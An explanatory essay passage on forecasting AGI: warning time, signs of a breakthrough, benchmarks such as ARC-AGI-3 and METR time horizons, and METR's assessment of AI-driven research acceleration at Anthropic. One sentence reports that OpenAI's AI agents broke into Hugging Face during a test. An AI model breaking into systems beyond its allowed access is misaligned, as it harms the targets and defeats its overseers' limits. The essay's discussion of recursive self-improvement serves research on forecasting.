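Byrnes would start from even odds that the next method goes from first paper to AGI in less than seven years. Some sceptics consider such speed extremely unlikely, but he objects that someone in 2018 would have said the same about language models, which hardly anyone took seriously as a path to AGI. Seven years later, language models had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

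Sceptics reply that language models weren't AGI after those seven years, so the example shows a lag of more than seven. They can also point to slower cases, such as the 42 years between Linnainmaa's 1970 version of backpropagation and AlexNet. But a new method today would start with far more computation, better software and many more engineers than backpropagation had. Someone who gives it less than a 10% chance of succeeding within seven years should explain which of the five kinds of work will take so long. Uncertainty about the lag justifies a wide range of estimates, including some short ones.

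### How much warning the world would get

The engineering lag matters for more than the date of AGI, because governments and companies can use it to prepare. They can only start once they see that the idea is important, so

warning time = engineering lag − recognition lag,

with both lags counted from the idea's first appearance. The table gives four examples. The recognition lags are illustrative, and so are all the other figures except the 5.4 years from the transformer to ChatGPT.

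| Case | Engineering lag | Recognition lag | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer to ChatGPT | 5.4 years | 3 years | 2.4 years |
| The same, with the engineering done twice as fast | 2.7 years | 3 years | None |
| A new method that existing data centres can run | 1.5 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| A method held up by reliability | 12 years | 3 years | 9 years |

The figure of three years in the first row is based on the assumption that people recognised the transformer's importance when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Many specialists recognised it sooner, but most of the public did so only when ChatGPT appeared, so they had no warning.

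Warning time is the difference between two lags, so a modest change in either can eliminate it. In the second row, doubling the speed of engineering cuts the warning from 2.4 years to zero. A short warning time is also hard to predict. Suppose the lags in the third row are each uncertain by about six months, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The expected warning is still six months, but there is a 24% chance that the system arrives before most people have noticed the idea.

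Recognizing a key idea early gives the world time to prepare, but it can also shorten that time by attracting money and people to the work. If four years of work remain when the field sees the idea's value, and the added money and people then double the pace, the world has two years to prepare instead of four.

Some people would also get more warning than others. If a company finds a method that takes 18 months to develop and keeps it secret throughout, its staff could have up to 18 months to prepare, while everyone else would have none.

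## Which signs would reveal a breakthrough

Governments and companies can use their warning time only if they notice that it has begun. For that they need a sign, meaning an event that makes it much more likely that AGI is near. A useful sign has four properties:

- it appears when AGI is near;
- it rarely appears when AGI is far away;
- it comes early enough for people to act;
- people agree on what it means before it happens.

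### What a sign can change

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why false alarms matter so much. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI is less than five years away. She then sees a sign that appears in 90% of cases where AGI is that near and in 40% of cases where it isn't. Out of 1,000 such situations, AGI is near in 100, and the sign appears in 90 of them. It also appears in 360 of the other 900. The chance that AGI is near, given the sign, is therefore

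90 / (90 + 360) = 20%.

If the sign appears in only 5% of the cases where AGI is far away, it produces 45 false alarms instead of 360, and the chance that AGI is near when the sign appears rises to 90/135, or 67%.

The absence of a sign can be strong evidence that AGI is not near, even if its presence is only weak evidence that AGI is near. If the first sign does not appear, the chance that AGI is near falls from 10% to 10/(10 + 540), or about 2%.

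Nobody can measure the 90% figure, because AGI has never arrived. False alarms are easier to count, but only if people say beforehand what a sign would mean. Otherwise, people who expect AGI soon will call an event a sign after it happens, people who don't will dismiss it, and neither group will have to record a mistake.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no agreed sign of AGI will come in time. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it 10% of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups didn't report the smoke, even when it made them cough.

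The usual explanation is that each person hides their worry, looks at the others, and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that the students had enough evidence but lacked social permission to act on it. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that the others hear it too, so anyone can leave without looking foolish.

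Yudkowsky thinks every sign of AGI will be open to dispute. When AI first does something impressive, it is often because the task was easier than people had thought, so sceptics can always say that the result shows more about the task than about AI. He also thinks leading researchers may not believe AGI is near until someone has already built it, because they will be waiting until they can see how to build it with their current tools, their work stops feeling difficult, or an AI's intelligence impresses them in ways that still seem magical.

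Grace (2021) replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that alarms don't reliably work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm also rang, and the person sitting with actors still stayed in the room. She thinks alarms mostly help by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or giving someone in authority a reason to order everyone out. Much of her evidence is informal, including videos and Twitter posts, but it shows that an alarm doesn't always get people to act.

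More broadly, Grace objects that people often act on a danger without any single moment of agreement. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few researchers, and bans on the responsible chemicals followed a 1976 report by the American National Academy of Sciences. Biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombining DNA after a small group raised concerns, although other scientists opposed them to the end. Grace expects embarrassment to slow people's response to AI but not stop it.

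She also points out that people *build* fire alarms. Someone chooses the threshold and the response long before there is any smoke, when people can propose them without looking frightened. Governments could do the same for AI by deciding now how they will respond to particular test results.

Public reactions in 2026 fit Grace's gradual picture better than Yudkowsky's. He had predicted that shortly before AGI, the heads of major research groups would still be writing articles against fears about AI. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and in September Dario Amodei called on the industry to coordinate its pace. The news agency ANI reports that Sam Altman agreed, but the Associated Press reports that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Worrying about AI is now much more socially acceptable than in 2017. But Yudkowsky's main claim was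 that people wouldn't agree on how near AGI is, and they still don't. If AGI is decades away, events in 2026 can't test his predictions about the last years before it.

### Chess, Go, conversation and the Olympiad

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with only fast search, special chips and a good deal of chess knowledge, and it couldn't do anything else. Some people had thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to win, but the victory wasn't a sign that AGI was less than ten years away.

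Go was a better candidate because searching ahead isn't enough to play it well. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a product of fairly general learning methods, unlike Deep Blue, but wrote that nobody could know whether AGI reliably follows such a victory within ten years. Ten years had passed by March 2026 without AGI under any demanding definition. AlphaGo's win was still a correct sign that learning methods would go further than most people expected.

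The Turing test has been no better as a sign of AGI. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. Few people concluded that AGI had arrived, since a five-minute conversation is a poor test of whether a system could do a job. The two-hour test in the "first general AI system" question is harder to pass by imitation alone.

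AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad a few months later. METR's David Rein described the resulting puzzle in Daniel Filan's podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. In September 2025, models could solve Olympiad problems that very few people can, but often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight.

All four tests involve abilities that people regard as signs of intelligence in each other. A machine may win an Olympiad medal by methods that teach it little about ordinary errands, such as booking a flight. It's natural to assume the machine could learn these errands too, because a human medalist almost certainly could.

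### Canaries

Chess became a candidate because it impressed people, and nobody had shown that other abilities depended on it. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a more systematic way to choose signs, which they name after the birds that warned miners of bad air. It has three steps:

1. Ask experts for milestones on the way to a particular event. Each expert answers from their own work, so machine learning researchers describe where current methods fail, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. The organisers then turn these limitations into milestones.
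2. Bring the experts together to draw a map of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow progress on B.
3. Look for milestones that have many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block the way to an important later milestone. These are the canaries.

Suppose the experts draw arrows from "remembers what it learns at work" to "runs a project for months", "improves at a job with practice" and "advises the same client for years", but none from "wins at chess". Memory would then be a canary, but winning at chess would not, however impressive it looked.

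With this method, experts must choose the sign and explain why it matters before anything happens. But Cremer and Whittlestone didn't carry it out with a full panel. Their example maps contain only their own suggestions, and they warn that drawing a good map can be a research project.

A map can also show the wrong dependencies. Experts who thought a machine would need lasting memory before it could help prove a famous theorem would have watched for progress on memory. They would have had no warning of the mathematical results of 2026, which came from models without such memory.

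### Tasks that people find easy

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles in 2019, suggests instead that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent a task that is easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) turns this into a rule that benchmarks should be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

Chollet's criterion should produce few false alarms, because a machine with a serious gap in its abilities would fail at something most people can do. But it gives no advance warning, since by definition a machine can't meet it before AGI exists. People might also wrongly conclude that a machine meets it because they haven't looked hard enough for a task the machine fails.

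A single benchmark built on the same rule can give an earlier sign. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, claims that the first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, was the only benchmark of its time to identify precisely when leading models began to reason about unfamiliar problems. For years, making language models bigger had hardly raised scores on it. ARC Prize measured GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, at 5% in 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 76% that December. The jump clearly showed a real change in method, but OpenAI had released an earlier reasoning model, o1, three months before, so the result mostly confirmed the change rather than giving advance warning of it.

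High scores on the puzzles later became harder to interpret. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses the same color code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. A company can also have a model generate similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, and train on millions of them, so that the test puzzles closely resemble ones the model has already practiced on.

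### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers tried to rule out shortcuts. They avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects, so general knowledge is of little help. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both in less than half the length of two separate programs. They also ran up to a million random moves on each game to check that luck alone wouldn't get a player past the first level.

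People can solve all the games. An AI's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people, so a system that tries everything scores badly even if it eventually wins. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

The best of the leading models scored 0.5% in March. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, took the weakness of language models on interactive tests as a sign of "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". In July ARC Prize measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30%. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

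A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, keeps a record of earlier moves and passes on its choices. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's model alike. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. OpenAI says Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize considers 62.7% the fair score to compare with other models' scores, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

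The 62.7% score is the better one for comparing Astra with other models, because otherwise part of the difference could come from the harness. Someone who wants to know what a complete system can do might reasonably prefer 99.9%, since a company can sell a model together with the software that manages its memory. Neither score would show that Astra meets the definition of AGI in *ARC-AGI-3*, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, because the games test only a small part of that ability.

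The gap that looked fundamental in March had mostly closed six months later. It is harder to say whether this means AGI is near, because companies could have trained on similar games in those six months, and the scores don't show whether they did. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a rise in scores would happen in 90% of cases where AGI is near and in 60% of cases where it isn't, since models have improved quickly on nearly every benchmark. If she had put the probability that AGI is near at 10%, she should raise it to only 14%. But if she had said in March that the chance of such a rise without AGI being near was 5%, she should now be at 67%, or explain why she has changed her mind about the test.

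### When a measure reaches its ceiling

A benchmark stops being a useful sign of a breakthrough once models answer nearly every question correctly. FrontierMath, for example, now has little room to show further progress. Rein notes that scores can also level off below 100% because some questions contain errors.

METR designed its time horizon to last longer by putting tasks that take people from seconds to hours on one scale. It fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When Rein spoke to Filan, the hardest tasks took people about six to ten hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length greater than any METR has tested, so METR has to extrapolate.

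METR also has few very long tasks. If a model completes 7 out of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%, so METR can't be sure whether the model's horizon is longer or shorter than those tasks. In May 2026 METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

Longer tasks would let METR measure more capable models, but they are expensive. If METR paid three people $100 an hour to attempt each of 50 month-long tasks, at 160 working hours per attempt, it would cost $2.4 million. A model might master the new tasks before METR had finished testing people on them. In the meantime, a model could go from completing tasks that take people days to completing tasks that take them months without the chart showing it.

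*Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, argues that METR's measurements on its original set of 170 tasks, which it has since revised, were unsound even below the ceiling. Most of the results for tasks longer than a minute came from 97 software tasks, with about three successful human attempts at each. METR recruited the people who attempted them mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, its staff were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside engineers. Witkin also found that about a third of the groups of tasks he could check had public solutions, which models might have memorised.

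Defenders of the chart reply that if all the human times are too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. That is correct, but Witkin suspects that the errors are larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. Suppose the chart shows the horizon growing from 5 minutes to 5 hours in two years. That is a 60-fold increase, or a doubling every 4.1 months. If an expert would need the full 5 minutes for the short task but only one hour for the long one, the increase is 12-fold, and the doubling time is 6.7 months.

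A model that completes tasks that took engineers hours can do more than one that completes only tasks that took them a few minutes, even if the chart's exact times are wrong. Witkin therefore goes too far in saying that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart. His criticism is much more damaging to forecasts that extend the curve to a particular year.

### New methods and more effort

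A jump in scores can come from a new method or from more work on an old one. *ARC-AGI-3* scores alone can't show which, because they don't account for how much computation or practice went into each model. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, similarly distinguishes a fundamentally new technique from an impressive new model. It predicts that reaching AGI within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models.

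The clearest sign of a new method would be a jump in performance with the same amount of training computation. More computation reduces a model's error along a known scaling curve, while a better method lowers the whole curve. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a new model should match last year's best with about a third of the computation. Matching it with a hundredth would represent 4.4 years of ordinary progress in one year.

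Outsiders can rarely do this calculation, because companies seldom publish how much computation their leading models used. Distillation can also mislead outsiders, because a distilled model looks very efficient to anyone who overlooks the computation used to train the original.

Better data efficiency would be another sign. Researchers could invent a task, give it to several models and plot how quickly each one improves with experience. A model that learned in ten attempts what older ones learned in a thousand would probably be using a better method, unless its training had included something similar. Such overlap is hard to rule out, as Gemini's knowledge of the ARC colour code shows.

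A final sign would be a new method that improves a model at work it wasn't trained for. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and a computer can check the answers exactly. If a company trained a model only on mathematics and programming problems, and the model also became much better at planning a marketing campaign, that would be evidence against the paper's argument. Outsiders would have to trust the company's account of the training, however.

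Higher spending, larger data centres, more computation per answer and rising scores on benchmarks that companies prepare for are all signs of more effort. An ablation can help find the real cause of a good result, as it did for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but researchers need access to the system to run one. If present methods are enough for AGI, it could arrive without any sign of a new method.

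| Sign | What it would show | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Victory at chess or Go | AI can master a hard problem with fixed rules | The method works only on games |
| Passing a short Turing test | AI can imitate human conversation | Judges have too little time to find its weaknesses |
| Olympiad gold | AI can solve hard problems with checkable answers | The skill doesn't carry over to ordinary work |
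| A canary milestone | Several later abilities are now within reach | The experts' map is wrong |
| Human-level score on ARC-AGI-3 | AI can learn unfamiliar games efficiently | The harness helped, or the model practised on similar games |
| Time horizon of several weeks | AI can complete long software projects | The human times are too long, or the tasks are too tidy |
| No task left that is easy for people and hard for AI | AGI has arrived by Chollet's criterion | People haven't searched hard enough |
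| Jump at equal computation | A more efficient method | The model imitates a larger one |
| Much better data efficiency | A better way of learning | The training data contained similar tasks |
| Improvement on untrained tasks | Skills that carry over to new fields | The company did train on those tasks |
| Sharply higher spending | Companies expect further progress | The companies are too optimistic |

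## AI speeding up AI research as a sign

As AI systems do more of the research, AGI could also come closer without any new method that outsiders would notice. Many forecasters therefore watch AI research acceleration, which is how much AI systems speed up the advance of AI capabilities by helping with the work. Faster research shortens the remaining engineering if present methods are enough for AGI, and raises the hazard rate of finding the missing idea if they are not. An idea with a hazard rate of 1 in 20 a year has a median wait of 13.9 years, which falls to 6.9 years if AI doubles the pace of research.

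Better AI could then speed up research further and lead to still better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months. That depends on whether the tools improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose AI's efficiency doubles in 12 months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The next two doublings take 9.6 and 7.7 months. Continuing the pattern would fit an unlimited number of doublings into five years, which is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow progress first. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress slows even though AI is still doing useful research.

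Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the automation of AI development into stages, from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that now delegate hours of work to other agents. In a possible last stage, agents build and train new models themselves. Progress could speed up well before then. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

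### From faster coding to faster progress

When people say that AI speeds up research, they may mean that programmers write code faster, that researchers get more done, or that models improve faster. The sizes of these speedups can differ greatly.

Suppose each researcher at a company spends 40% of her week writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes her coding ten times faster, a week's work takes 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of a week, so she is 1.56 times as productive. But the company has no more chips for experiments than before. If algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the product of research labour and computation for experiments, it speeds up by a factor of √1.56 = 1.25. Suppose also that half of the improvement in models comes from better algorithms and half from bigger training runs, which grow at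 the same pace as before. Overall progress is then 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.13 times as fast.

| Quantity | Coding 10 times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's output | 1.56 times | 1.67 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.25 times | 1.29 times |
| Overall progress | 1.13 times | 1.15 times |

In this example, AI would have to make researchers about 5.8 times as productive to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and faster coding alone could never raise their productivity that much. Lifland and colleagues likewise call a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The numbers in the example are invented. AI would have a larger effect if it also helped researchers choose experiments that needed less computation.

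According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the example, a twelvefold increase in research labour would make overall progress 2.2 times as fast. But the answers came from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers them very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had criticized an earlier survey because readers didn't know what the question was or how long people had spent on it.

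### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 key employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training computation and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done by itself. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

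The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an analysis by METR that used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

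METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, Rodriguez reports that almost every version still showed progress about twice as fast. But Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. If Anthropic was catching up, part of its acceleration is weak evidence of how fast the whole field can go.

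Three unreleased models strongly influenced the result. According to The Indian Express, they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. In its published report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 without the newest models. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could still argue this.

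The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the jump still matters. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and Rodriguez reports that allowing for this lowers Ord's estimate to 1.4 times the old rate. If the old rate was 15 points a year, growth at 1.9 times that rate would be 28.5 points, and Ord would attribute about 7.5 of them to the one-off gain. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. Both could be right, because a company can put an unusually large share of steadily growing computation into one model.

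Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR's main reasons for its conclusion were in the material Anthropic had redacted, which left only the benchmark scores public. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check the redacted material. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to test the result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts that any of these would have sustained it for so long. The speed-up also began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but that timing is poor evidence of what is causing the acceleration now, because METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

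METR found no shortage of ideas, data or computation serious enough to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times. Its estimate could also be too high because the index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again and AI may soon automate more of the research.

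Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed, but not what it was. Even with that evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.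 He promised that Anthropic would publish a report with its own analysis in the following weeks.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Using the company's private figures, METR got 1.97, according to Rodriguez. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

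On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. According to a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 from the day before, that model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but the statement to investors is partly a forecast, so it adds less to METR's measurement than a new measurement would.

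### From 1.7 times to 2027

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their update on the same day as Anthropic's filing. They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives about the same answer. The measured acceleration adds 0.9 to the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, for a total of 1.72 times the old rate. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.24 to 2.6.

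Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026. They estimated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. One of their several methods for estimating the date extrapolates the growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

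| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extending growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up |
| Extending staff's reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 | Staff can judge their own gains |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI does | Late 2027 | The ratings are sound and keep rising |
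| Extending the productivity gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps bringing a larger gain |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 | Better software is enough to keep research accelerating |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 | The rest of the model is right |

The six dates are close together but not independent, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data about itself. An error in either would move several dates at once. The February date is also questionable because it comes from the rare runs of a model that had treated the observed speed-up as very unlikely, and Lifland and colleagues haven't settled why the model was wrong. The date is later if the runs must also match an AI speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

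Predicting an arrival date also requires an estimate of how much progress remains. If a superhuman AI researcher were two years away at the old pace, progress at 1.9 times that pace would reach it in about 13 months, near the end of 2027. At Ord's 1.4 times, it would take 17 months, until spring 2028. If it were five years away at the old pace, even the faster rate would take until mid-2029. METR's assessment provides much more information about the pace than about how much progress remains, which depends on how benchmark scores relate to the ability to run a research programme.

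Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the relationship is weak. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work, which is messier than a benchmark. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. This is a good reason to doubt the distance that the AI Futures Project assumes. It doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

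How much a forecaster should change her mind also depends on what she expected. Suppose she accepted the model's 4%, and thinks METR would reach its conclusion in 80% of cases where AI had really caused such a speed-up and 20% of cases where it hadn't. Out of 1,000 cases, METR would reach that conclusion in 224 and be right in 32 of them, so the speed-up would have only a 14% chance of being real. If she had started at 30%, the same evidence would raise her estimate to 63%.

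There were reasons to start higher than 4%. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, and thezvi was surprised mainly that other people were surprised. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year and now says he was seriously wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and whose biological anchors model put transformative AI around 2050, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

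### Discoveries in public

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should become more frequent outside AI companies too. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, from August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for recent changes in long series of public results. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warn that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. People reported 6 in the encryption library OpenSSL in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI had found at least 18 of those. Reports for the data transfer program cURL rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. But many of the new finds are minor. Of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities with a link to AI, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. One database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities in the first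 half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have used. That gap may narrow, since attackers often exploit a vulnerability months or years after it becomes public.

Mathematics has probably accelerated too. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, nearly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July. More papers don't necessarily mean more important results, so the study also counted solutions to problems on established lists. AI helped solve three of these in 2026, including one about the Jacobian conjecture from the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of problems for the 21st century. However, three is a small number, and the longer list of Erdős problems lacks reliable dates.

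Cunningham and Rush examined seven series on optimisation, which means making algorithms faster or more efficient, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, and its progress in 2026 looks similar. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, competitors have cut the time about 700-fold since 2019, but five contributions from AI account for a fairly small share of that reduction. An AI system cut the record in a similar image-recognition contest by about 23%, which was not outstanding compared with earlier gains in that contest.

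This matters because AI would have to find better algorithms to speed up its own development. If AI can't yet improve public algorithms faster than people do, it's surprising that it has nearly doubled the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

Secrecy could explain the difference. Companies have strong reasons to hide improvements to their training methods, and METR later found faster progress in non-public data at Anthropic, which makes this explanation more likely. Anthropic has also limited how much its public models help with developing leading language models, which might slow progress in the public training contests. But neither secrecy nor these limits explain why language models have contributed so little to Stockfish, which is open to anyone. Only one accepted change in its code history credits a language model, and that change made the program 0.6% faster.

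Money probably explains some of the pattern. In April Anthropic announced it was donating up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and no comparable sum has gone into chess programs. The areas also differ in difficulty, since an old program may contain thousands of overlooked flaws, while people have already spent years removing the easy inefficiencies from entries in a popular contest. Ease of checking is a less convincing explanation, because a computer can measure a program's speed at least as easily as it can confirm a vulnerability.

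Some of the series could hardly have shown an acceleration even if there had been one. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, has only annual speed figures, the latest from 2025. The study also appeared before Anthropic had finished training two of the three unreleased models. This makes it fairly good evidence that AI had not transformed public work on algorithms by August, but weak evidence about what was happening inside the companies in October.

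### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can measure a model after its release, count public discoveries and read what companies choose to publish. They can also follow revenue, but it can misleadingly suggest acceleration. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company was speeding up.

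Outsiders can't see the scores of unreleased models, how efficient a company's latest training methods are, or how much of the research AI does. Companies publish some of these figures, but they choose which ones and often do the measuring themselves. Anthropic has conflicting incentives. A company about to sell shares may want to appear to be progressing quickly, but admitting that it has met the threshold commits it to stronger security.

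Faster progress also makes secrecy matter more. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one and progress doubles in speed, that six-month gap amounts to a year of progress at the old rate. A forecaster who relies on public models could then see a steady trend for months after the pace had changed.

An outside evaluator with access to internal data can shorten that delay, as METR did, but readers must trust the evaluator. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, but even that would cover only one company. For now, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its faster benchmark progress came with equally fast progress on real research.
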